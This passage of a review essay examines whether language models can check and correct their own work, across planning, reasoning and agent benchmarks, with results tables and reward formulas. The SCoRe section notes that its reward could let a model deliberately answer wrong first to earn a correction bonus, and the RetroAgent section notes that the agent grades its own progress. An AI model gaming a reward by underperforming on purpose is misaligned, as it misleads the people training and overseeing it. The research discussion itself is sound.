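Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested how much depends on the verifier. They ran the loop with GPT-4 as the generator and compared two kinds of verifier, GPT-4 itself and a sound program. They used 100 instances from each of four domains and allowed up to 15 rounds. The first domain was the Game of 24. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, a hand has to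 rearrange a few blocks into given stacks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure, but the actions and properties have misleading names, such as "succumb" for an action. The scores are percentages of instances solved:

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
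| Sound verifier says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier names all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh answers, sound verifier | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh answers, sound verifier | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered the score in every domain except Blocksworld. With a sound verifier, the same model did much better in all four.

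For the rows with fresh answers, the harness simply sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain, and on three of the domains 25 fresh answers beat every version with feedback. Fresh answers also take less compute, since the prompt doesn't grow with each round. But more answers helped little without a verifier to choose among them, as the last row shows.

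Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little. Their results support this in three of the domains, but not in Blocksworld, where the model solved 87% of the 100 tasks when told the first error and only 60% when told just that the plan was wrong. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. In an earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), the scores were 86% when VAL named the first error and 74% with a bare rejection. With only 50 tasks, that gap could be luck, but together the two results suggest that knowing which step is impossible helps in Blocksworld.

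### Why GPT-4 was a poor verifier

People who are optimistic about self-critique often assume that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A program can check a colouring by looking at each connection once, while finding a colouring can require an enormous search. Stechly and colleagues doubted that this would help a language model, because they think such models retrieve approximate answers rather than run a procedure. They measured GPT-4's errors as a verifier directly. The last column below adds the accuracy a verifier would get on the same solutions by rejecting them all.

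| Domain | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

Accuracy alone is misleading here because most of the solutions were wrong. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored almost 80% by rejecting nearly every solution. In graph colouring, it would have scored higher if it had rejected all of them. The loop did so badly there because GPT-4 rejected correct answers, wrote worse ones, and ran out of rounds.

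GPT-4's written critiques had similar problems. In graph colouring, they cited connections that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues gave it a set of expressions that all equal 24. It calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some answers after working out that they were right.

### How often is an accepted plan right?

A simple formula connects these error rates to the quality of what the loop produces. Suppose each draft is right with probability p. The verifier has a false-negative rate n, the share of right drafts it rejects, and a false-positive rate f, the share of wrong drafts it accepts. Then a share p(1 − n) of all drafts is both right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong but accepted. The share of accepted drafts that are right is therefore

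p(1 − n) / [p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f].

For Blocksworld, p = 0.40, n = 0.155 and f = 0.186. The numerator is 0.40 × 0.845 = 0.338. The wrong drafts add 0.60 × 0.186 = 0.112 to the denominator, bringing it to 0.450. The result is 0.338 / 0.450, or about 75%.

The formula gives a result higher than p only if 1 − n is larger than f, so a verifier helps only if it accepts right drafts more often than wrong ones. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the right solutions and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so the formula gives 11%, which is worse than the 16% GPT-4 got with a single answer. With a sound verifier, f is zero, and the result is 100% as long as p is above zero and the verifier accepts some of the right drafts.

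In Blocksworld, however, the loop solved 55% rather than the 75% the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the drafts are independent, that all tasks are equally hard, and that the loop can run until the verifier accepts a draft. Each assumption could account for part of the gap.

The limit on rounds accounts for little of the gap between 55% and 75%. In Valmeekam and colleagues' own run of the 100 tasks, which also scored 55%, GPT-4 accepted 54 correct plans and 38 wrong ones, and the other eight tasks ran out of rounds. Of the 92 accepted plans, 59% were correct, still well below 75%.

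Unequal difficulty among tasks probably matters more. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each task, 15 fresh answers would include a right one in 1 − 0.6¹⁵ of cases, or more than 99.9%. The actual figure with the sound verifier was 68%, so there must have been many tasks on which GPT-4 almost never wrote a valid plan.

Extra rounds do harm on those tasks because each one gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong plan. In the extreme case, GPT-4 would always solve 40 of the tasks and never solve the other 60. With a false-positive rate of 18.6%, the verifier rejects a single wrong plan 81.4% of the time, but it would reject 15 in a row only about 5% of the time. The loop would then accept wrong plans on about 57 of the 60 tasks GPT-4 never solves, and only 41% of all accepted plans would be right. The observed 59% lies between this 41% and the 75% expected if all tasks were equally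 hard.

The drafts weren't independent either. Each prompt contained the earlier plans and critiques, so a misleading critique could make the next draft worse. The same model also wrote and checked the plans, so it may have been most likely to miss the kinds of mistakes it tended to make. Later drafts may also have been worse than first drafts. Only 31% of the 500 Blocksworld plans in the verifier test were correct, and with p = 0.31 the formula gives 67%.

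Valmeekam and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 84%, which is compatible with the 18.6% because it covers only the final plan for each task. The loop stops when GPT-4 accepts a plan, so the wrong plans it rejected usually didn't become final plans and weren't counted. The 18.6% is therefore the better guide to how GPT-4 would judge a new plan.

### A critic that checks every step

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind later got much better results from self-critique, using models from 2024 and no outside verifier in the loop (*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, 2025). On Blocksworld with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 85.5% over up to ten rounds of critique. When it judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, it reached 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it got with VAL as the verifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet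 rose from 68.0% to 89.5%, and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

Bohnet and colleagues used a critique prompt to have the model check each action as VAL does, by finding the preconditions, checking whether they held, and writing out the resulting state. They then removed parts of the prompt and tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. About 56% of its first plans were right.

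| What the critique prompt contained | Score after ten rounds of critique |
|---|---|
| A request to verify the plan by reasoning step by step | 57.5% |
| A request to verify each action | 64.0% |
| The three-part procedure for each action | 74.4% |
| The procedure and the PDDL rules of the domain | 79.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from telling the model how to check the plan, while a general request for a critique gained almost nothing. This helps explain the earlier failures, because Valmeekam and colleagues described the domain to GPT-4 but let it write its verdict in any form. But the critique prompt may not be the whole explanation, since the two groups used different models and Bohnet and colleagues also put 16 worked examples into the planning prompt.

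The main experiments did not include a run that used the same number of calls to generate fresh plans. Generating more plans would probably not have produced these gains by itself, since the agent still needs a way to choose among them, and a majority vote over 15 plans gained only two points in Stechly and colleagues' test. But without a comparison to fresh plans, it is hard to tell how much the written critique helped beyond its verdict.

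On a harder set of delivery problems, the method raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. False positives were the most common error, and false negatives were rare. Bohnet and colleagues argue that self-critique suits planning better than general reasoning because planning tasks have explicit rules for checking each step. Results on ordinary questions and mathematics have been less encouraging.

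A critic also needs to know the current state of the world. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added one to a ReAct agent that acted step by step, in tasks where an impossible action ended the run. The critic reviewed each action before the agent took it, but it was the same model reading the same history, and it couldn't observe the world itself. With GPT-4o, the success rate was 40% without the critic and 35% with it, and none of the four models improved. Impossible actions ended 67% of runs without the critic and 66% with it. The critic mainly used up time, raising the share of runs that reached the step limit from 0.6% to 15%.

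### Do newer models still need a verifier?

Models have become far better at writing plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 new tasks based on an international planning competition. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best specialised planning program solved 234. The tasks were much larger than those in the GPT-4 tests. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, and some valid plans had more than 200 steps. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

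The older planning tests are now close to solved. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash alone averages about 97% on four sets of planning tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 scored 4%. Adding an elaborate system of agents built around PDDL changed that average by only 0.1 points, but it raised GPT-5-mini from 76.6% to 91.6%.

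A model's skill at judging plans can differ from its skill at writing them. In *ACPBench* (2024), a set of questions about actions and plans, GPT-4o had the most trouble deciding whether a plan was valid, scoring 52.5% on the multiple-choice version of that task. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on a harder version of the same benchmark and found that two separate abilities best explained the results. The first, which covers checking whether an action is possible, working out its effects and validating a plan, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, which covers judging whether a goal is reachable and which intermediate states every solution has to pass through, barely improved. These results are more encouraging for critics that check finished plans than for methods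 like Tree of Thoughts, which need the second ability to score unfinished ones.

GPT-4's error rates from 2024 therefore probably don't apply to the best models of late 2026. But better plans also leave fewer errors for a critic to catch. If 97% of first drafts are right, even a perfect verifier can raise accuracy by at most three percentage points. Verifiers matter more on hard tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL before counting it. Where a formal description already exists, this check takes almost no compute compared with the model's own reasoning.

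### PreFlect: comparing a plan with known mistakes

Most tasks people give agents have no PDDL description. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead give the critic a list of typical planning mistakes. To make the list, they had an agent attempt each practice question three times and kept the questions with both successes and failures. A model compared the successful and failed attempts and named the planning error that distinguished them. Another step merged similar errors, and the researchers removed those that were too narrow. Three remained: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, choosing a tool that can't do the job, and reading sources too superficially.

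Before the agent acts, a reflector compares the agent's plan with this list and revises the plan if it finds a match. If the agent gets stuck, it can make a new plan, which the reflector also checks. In one example, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol in the banner of a website that no longer existed. After 14 fruitless steps, it planned to download the banner from an internet archive. The agent's tool for visiting pages couldn't retrieve images, so the reflector changed the plan to reading the archived page's source code, which contained a link to a glossary with the answer.

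Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches and other tools. With GPT-4.1, the basic agent answered 46.1% correctly. Adding Self-Refine or Reflexion raised this to 49.7%, and PreFlect raised it to 58.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PreFlect raised the score from 50.3% to 59.4%. PreFlect increased the cost of the GPT-4.1 run by about 18%, from $46 to $54.

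Criticising the plan in advance accounts for less than half of the gain, however. Without the ability to replan during the task, PreFlect with GPT-4.1 scored 51.5%. That is nine more correct answers than the basic agent and only three more than Reflexion or Self-Refine, too few to show that criticism before acting is better than criticism afterwards. Removing the list of mistakes also lowered the score, to 50.3%. The reflector found fault with 74% of plans, which could mean either that most plans were poor or that it raised many false alarms.

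### Do good-looking plans succeed, and do agents follow them?

Jia and colleagues tested how well a model can judge plans without formal rules. Their judges, which used Claude Sonnet 4, read the records of finished attempts, so they had more information than a critic that sees only a plan. Together, the judges for goals, plans and actions found 95% of the errors that human experts had marked in a set of test records. The judge for plan quality was the weakest. It found 10 of 14 planning errors, but only 37% of the errors it reported were on the experts' list, though some of the others may have been real errors that the experts missed. Fourteen cases are also too few for a precise estimate. This judge was the least consistent when scoring the same record several times.

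Even a consistent score may not predict success. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a Gemma 4 model rate plans for household tasks in ALFWorld from 0 to 3. The correlation between a plan's rating and the attempt's success never exceeded 0.18. Most plans got high ratings, which leaves little room for a correlation, but how the agent carried out its plan clearly mattered. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plans had the same average rating, 2.84, in two setups. An ordinary ReAct agent that received the plan in its prompt succeeded in 48% of tasks. The success rate was 64% when the harness took the agent through the plan one step at a time and had it update the remaining steps after each result.

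Agents often depart from their own plans. Oota and colleagues checked whether ReAct agents carried out the declared steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between. The share that did ranged from 12% for Gemma 4 on software repairs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on web tasks, and it fell as plans got longer. These figures are rough, because the automatic check agreed only weakly with human annotators, who agreed just as weakly with each other. A departure isn't always a mistake, since an agent may have learned something that makes the plan obsolete.

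Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied what happens when people supply the plan. They analysed 21,120 attempts to fix faults in real software by a programming agent using GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, change the code, and test the change. Their compliance score is the cube root of the product of three numbers: the share of phases the agent carried out, the share it began in the right order, and a number that falls below 1 if it added phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, changes it and submits the result without reproducing the fault or testing the change gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so its score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

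All four models repaired more faults with the standard plan than without a plan, and compliance was generally higher in successful attempts. Compliance may not have caused the success, because easy faults also make a plan easier to follow. The experiments that changed the plan are stronger evidence. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results, while a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Liu and colleagues also found that adding even sensible phases early in the plan could reduce success, especially if those phases didn't match how the model usually worked.

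## Can a model correct itself without outside feedback, and can training teach it?

A planning agent can compare its steps with written rules, but ordinary questions and mathematics problems often have no such rules, so the model has to rely on its own judgement alone. Self-Refine and Reflexion had raised hopes for this intrinsic self-correction. Huang and colleagues then argued that the models of 2023 couldn't do it for reasoning, and that the experiments that seemed to show otherwise had three faults.

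### Labels, extra calls and weak first prompts

One fault was oracle feedback. Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version the harness used the known answers as labels and stopped as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and the scores are percentages of correct answers:

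| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, no labels | Up to two rounds, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |

Every score rose with labels and fell without them. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 to 178 without labels and rose to 195 with them. If it also fixed four wrong answers in the run without labels, it must have changed about 17 right answers to wrong ones.

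The labels help even a model that learns nothing from its review. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining options each time the harness rejected an answer, two guesses would have corrected half its errors and raised its score to about 88%, compared with the 89.7% it actually scored with labels.

GPT-3.5's review prompt told it to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three more neutral prompts with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. None of them improved accuracy, though the size of the drop varied with the wording. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points after two rounds, and Llama-2's fell by 20 to 32.

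The comparisons also failed to account for the number of model calls. One round of review takes three calls and two rounds take five, while the baseline usually gets one. A fair baseline would use the same number of calls to generate separate answers and take the most common one. Huang and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of calls, this kind of voting did better than debate between copies of a model.

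The remaining fault was a poor first prompt. In Self-Refine's constrained-generation task, the first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all the given concepts, but the feedback prompt told it to look for missing ones. With this first prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo covered 53.0% of the concepts, and self-correction raised coverage to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to the first prompt to use all the concepts, the model covered 81.8% in a single call. Self-correction, which took seven calls, then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

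### Why good first answers make self-correction harder

Self-correction raises a score only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. This means that r / b, the rate of fixing wrong answers divided by the rate of spoiling right ones, has to exceed p / (1 − p), the ratio of right to wrong first answers. When half the first answers are right, the review only has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. When 95.5% are right, as with GPT-4 on GSM8K, it has to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate it spoils right ones. Models with more accurate first answers therefore need much better judgement to gain from a review.

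*MatSciBench* (2025), a test in materials science, fits this pattern. Five models that answered without extended thinking reviewed their own solutions, making 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to lose.

Huang and colleagues say this happened because the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of GSM8K problems, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. They also suggest that if a model is well trained and the first prompt is good, the first answer is already the best the model can do. Asking the model to review that answer adds no information about the problem, but it changes the prompt and can bias the model towards a different answer.

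### Models fixed errors better when told where they were

A failed correction could mean that the model didn't find the error or that it couldn't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For most of the tasks, human annotators marked the first wrong step. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

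The annotators had no special knowledge and agreed almost perfectly, but even the best of the five models, GPT-4, identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of solutions. Examining every step in writing did not always help, since it led the models to raise more false alarms about solutions without errors.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 write the marked step again, without telling it what was wrong, until it produced something different, for up to eight tries. The model then continued from there. They also ran a control with a randomly chosen step.

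| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

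When given the true location of the mistake, PaLM 2 fixed about two to three times as many wrong answers as when given a random location. It also changed some right answers to wrong ones, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. On the object-tracking task, the method would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. It would break even at a starting accuracy of about 87%, but this estimate is rough because only three of the 45 right answers in that task became wrong.

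The experiment shows that finding the error was the larger obstacle for PaLM 2. It doesn't show that the model could correct itself, because being given the error's location is a kind of oracle feedback. Difficulty finding errors also appeared in Self-Refine's failures, which mostly came from bad feedback, and in GPT-4's poor verdicts on plans. In simulations, a tool for locating errors had to be right about 60 to 70% of the time for backtracking to help on most tasks. Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to locate errors, and it beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks it had not trained on. Its best score was 37.7%, still too low for practical use, but its advantage over PaLM 2 suggested that training could improve error detection.

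### Replies to the objection

Huang and colleagues did not object to feedback from tools. If a programming task comes with tests, running them gives the model real information, and the error messages can help it find the fault. Reflexion's self-written tests are a mixed case, since they could be wrong, but running them still provides information the model didn't have before.

They also limited their claim to reasoning, so Self-Refine's gains in dialogue and sentiment, where faults are easier to see, don't contradict it. Tasks with explicit constraints are also easier to check, but the constrained-generation test shows that stating the constraints clearly in the first prompt may be more efficient than correcting the output later.

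A more direct reply is that the models needed a better way to check their answers. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the request to look for mistakes with a new problem. Suppose Keith has 20 books, Jason has 21, and the model answers that they have 41 together. The harness hides the 20 and prompts the model to work out how many books Keith has, given that Jason has 21 and the total is 41. If the model gets 20, the harness accepts the first answer. Otherwise it repeats the original question with a hint that the answer is probably not 41. The harness compares the recovered number with the hidden one, so the model never has to judge its own work.

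With GPT-3.5-Turbo, this method raised the score on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, from 51.3% to 65.2%, while an ordinary request for self-correction lowered it to 48.7%. The score rose from 40.3% to 48.0% on factual questions and from 72.9% to 75.5% on CommonSenseQA. These results count against a general claim that GPT-3.5 could not correct itself. But they don't answer Huang and colleagues' second objection, because the method makes several calls per question and the main comparisons did not include a vote among the same number of separate answers.

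### SCoRe: rewarding a better second attempt

Prompts can only draw on the judgement a model already has. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) tries to improve that judgement by changing the weights. Its method, SCoRe, trains one model to answer a problem, then answer it again after a prompt suggesting there might be an error. The training program uses the correct answers to compute rewards, but the model gets no such help at test time.

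In one of their examples, the trained model must find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. It first reduces the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly states that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. On the second attempt, it replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, and gets 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3. This method also avoids the large number that led to the error.

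Kumar and colleagues tried to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct itself using several versions of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of successful corrections. They found two problems. Some models learned to make almost no changes. One of these, whose training data included pairs with a correct answer followed by another correct answer, scored 55.0% on both attempts and changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Other models learned to correct the mistakes in the training examples but not the new mistakes they made themselves, because training had changed how they wrote their first answers.

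Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But the model can still learn to leave its first answer unchanged. Giving its best answer first and then copying it can earn as much reward in training as correcting itself, and copying is easier to learn. SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages.

In Stage I, only the second answer earns a reward for being correct. If y₁ and y₂ are the two answers to a problem x, y* is the correct answer, and r(y, y*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model learns to maximise the average of

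r(y₂, y*) − β₂ · D(π, π₀).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first answers of the current model, π, have moved from those of the original model, π₀. A large β₂ keeps the first answers, including their mistakes, almost unchanged, so the model can improve its score only by changing the second answer.

Stage II rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. Leaving out a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, the total is

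r(y₁, y*) + r(y₂, y*) + α[r(y₂, y*) − r(y₁, y*)].

Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. These are the totals for α = 2, chosen here as an illustration:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for correctness | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Changing a right answer to a wrong one now earns the lowest reward, which discourages careless changes. But the formula as written gives a higher reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. This doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where 60.0% of first answers were correct both with and without the bonus.

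Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the HumanEval programming problems, for which they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. The last two columns give percentages of all problems:

| Benchmark and method | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
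| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| MATH, best supervised version | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, untrained model | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

On MATH, the model's second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than its first before training and 4.4 points higher after it, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. In programming, it did learn to correct errors, since the share of problems it turned from wrong to right nearly doubled.

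Part of SCoRe's final score comes from ordinary practice at mathematics. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on single answers only, its first answer was right 61.8% of the time. SCoRe's second answer was just 2.6 points better and took an extra call. Kumar and colleagues also compared ways to use a fixed budget, as Huang and colleagues had asked. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among separate answers gained 7.4%, while using half the budget for separate answers and half for correcting each of them gained 10.5%. For this trained model, correcting answers helped more than generating additional ones. It was trained for only one round of correction, so further rounds might not help.

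### RetroAgent: learning to judge a whole trial

A model solving a math problem can reread its entire solution, but an agent that shops or moves boxes has to judge a long trajectory in which an early action may have caused a failure much later. In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models, mainly Qwen-2.5-7B, to make this judgment alongside the task.

After each trial, the agent writes a reflection with three parts: an estimate, φ, of the share of subtasks it completed (from 0 to 1), a prediction of whether the trial succeeded, and a lesson to store in memory. In the version with trained reflection, the agent gets only its own trajectory and must infer the outcome from it.

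The training program uses the estimate φ to reward partial progress. For each task it keeps a baseline, Φ, which is the highest success rate of any earlier group of trials. A trial earns an extra reward of max(0, φ − Φ). If the best group so far solved the task 25% of the time and the agent estimates that it completed 60% of the task in a failed trial, that trial earns 0.35. A shopping agent can learn from having found the right product even if it then bought the wrong colour. As the agent improves, Φ rises, and the same partial success stops earning a reward.

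The agent awards itself this bonus, so it needs an incentive to judge accurately. It therefore earns a separate reward when its reflection correctly predicts the trial's outcome. The formula multiplies this reward by the reward for the trial. If a failed trial earns zero, the agent gets no credit for recognising the failure, which seems at odds with teaching it to notice its mistakes.

For half the trials in training, the harness also adds lessons from the memory to the prompt. It ranks each lesson by

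αs + (1 − α)[u + κ√(ln N / n)],

where s is the similarity between the current task and the one that produced the lesson, u is a running average of how well trials went when the agent had the lesson, n is how often the harness has used it, and N is the total number of uses of all lessons. The last term favours lessons that have had few chances. The average u can mislead, since a useless lesson will score well if it happens to come up on easy tasks.

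These are the success rates of Qwen-2.5-7B. GRPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning, here without reflection:

| Task | Reflexion, no training | GRPO | RetroAgent, untrained reflection | RetroAgent, trained reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 42.7 | 77.3 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| WebShop | 28.8 | 66.9 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 4.3 | 11.2 | 32.6 | 38.3 |
| MineSweeper | 7.4 | 39.3 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

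On WebShop, about half of the 15.4-point gain over GRPO came not from reflection but from discounting, which changes how the reward depends on the length of a trial. GRPO with discounting and no reflection reached 74.7%. Rewarding accurate reflection raised the score from 75.8% to 82.3% in an otherwise identical set-up. Zhang and colleagues also found that untrained reflections became less accurate as the agent got better at the task, perhaps because the remaining mistakes were harder to recognise.

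The lessons helped only when the harness chose them well. When it chose them by similarity alone, the WebShop score fell from 74.7% to 70.1%. By the end of training, the agent had absorbed much of what it needed into its weights, since it still scored 77.1% with the memory removed. An agent trained with plain GRPO made up most of its disadvantage when it could retry, solving 97.1% of the WebShop tasks within three attempts, against 99.0% for RetroAgent. The benefit of training the reflections also isn't dependable, since with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the Sokoban score from 39.1% to 24.5%.

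### Reflections as training material

Reflection can also help when it is used only during training. In *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an agent makes several attempts at each training task, and a second model, the reflector, rewrites the failed ones using feedback from the environment. The agent then trains on its own successes and on the rewritten attempts that pass the same check. At test time it uses neither the reflector nor feedback. On ALFWorld, Llama-2-7B rose from 8.9% to 37.3% when it trained only on its own successes, and adding the rewritten attempts gained another 14.1 points. On HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B gained 7.6 points from its own successes and only two more from the rewritten attempts. Relying on oracle feedback is much less of a problem here than in Reflexion, because people who build training tasks usually have the answers.

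In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea for agents whose tools sometimes fail. They built 557 simulated services and made them return errors modelled on 24,510 real ones. Nine models attempted the tasks, and another model compared successes with failures to write 1,170 short rules for recovery. The researchers then put a matching rule into Qwen3-8B's prompt and collected three kinds of successful continuation: recovering from the point of the error, starting again with a better plan, and responding to a correction from a simulated user. They removed the rule from the text before training, so the model had to learn to recover without being told how. They then used reinforcement learning to reward success when some tools were unreliable.

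Agent-Reflex averaged 58.6 on five benchmarks of tool use, while the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 40.2, or 44.7 with Reflexion. Training the model in simulated services without special material on reflection raised its score to 53.6, so reflection probably accounts for no more than about five points of the gain. On a benchmark with faulty tools and confusing users, Agent-Reflex scored 29.1 and Reflexion 13.7, but larger models did better, with GPT-5.2 scoring 55.8. Removing the examples of recovery from the point of the error hurt performance more than any other change to the training data.

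### Do reasoning models notice their own errors?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Many of them check earlier steps without being prompted. This is still intrinsic self-correction, but it happens before the model gives its answer, so a test that starts from the finished answer covers only the errors that this checking missed.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied why ordinary models so seldom do this. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the beginning of the model's own reply. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually point out the mistake, but if the same sentence stands in its own reply, it may simply stop there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

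1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, so they recovered from errors in their own replies only about a third as often. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models without reasoning training could recover from errors inserted into their reasoning.

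Tsui traces the difference to training data. In common training sets for ordinary models, the typical example contains no words that could mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training an ordinary model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. After an inserted error, several reasoning models most often began with a correction word.

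Inserted errors are a poor guide to a model's natural mistakes, though. When Tsui presented errors that models had made as a user's errors, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, and if so, a habit of writing "Wait" would not help.

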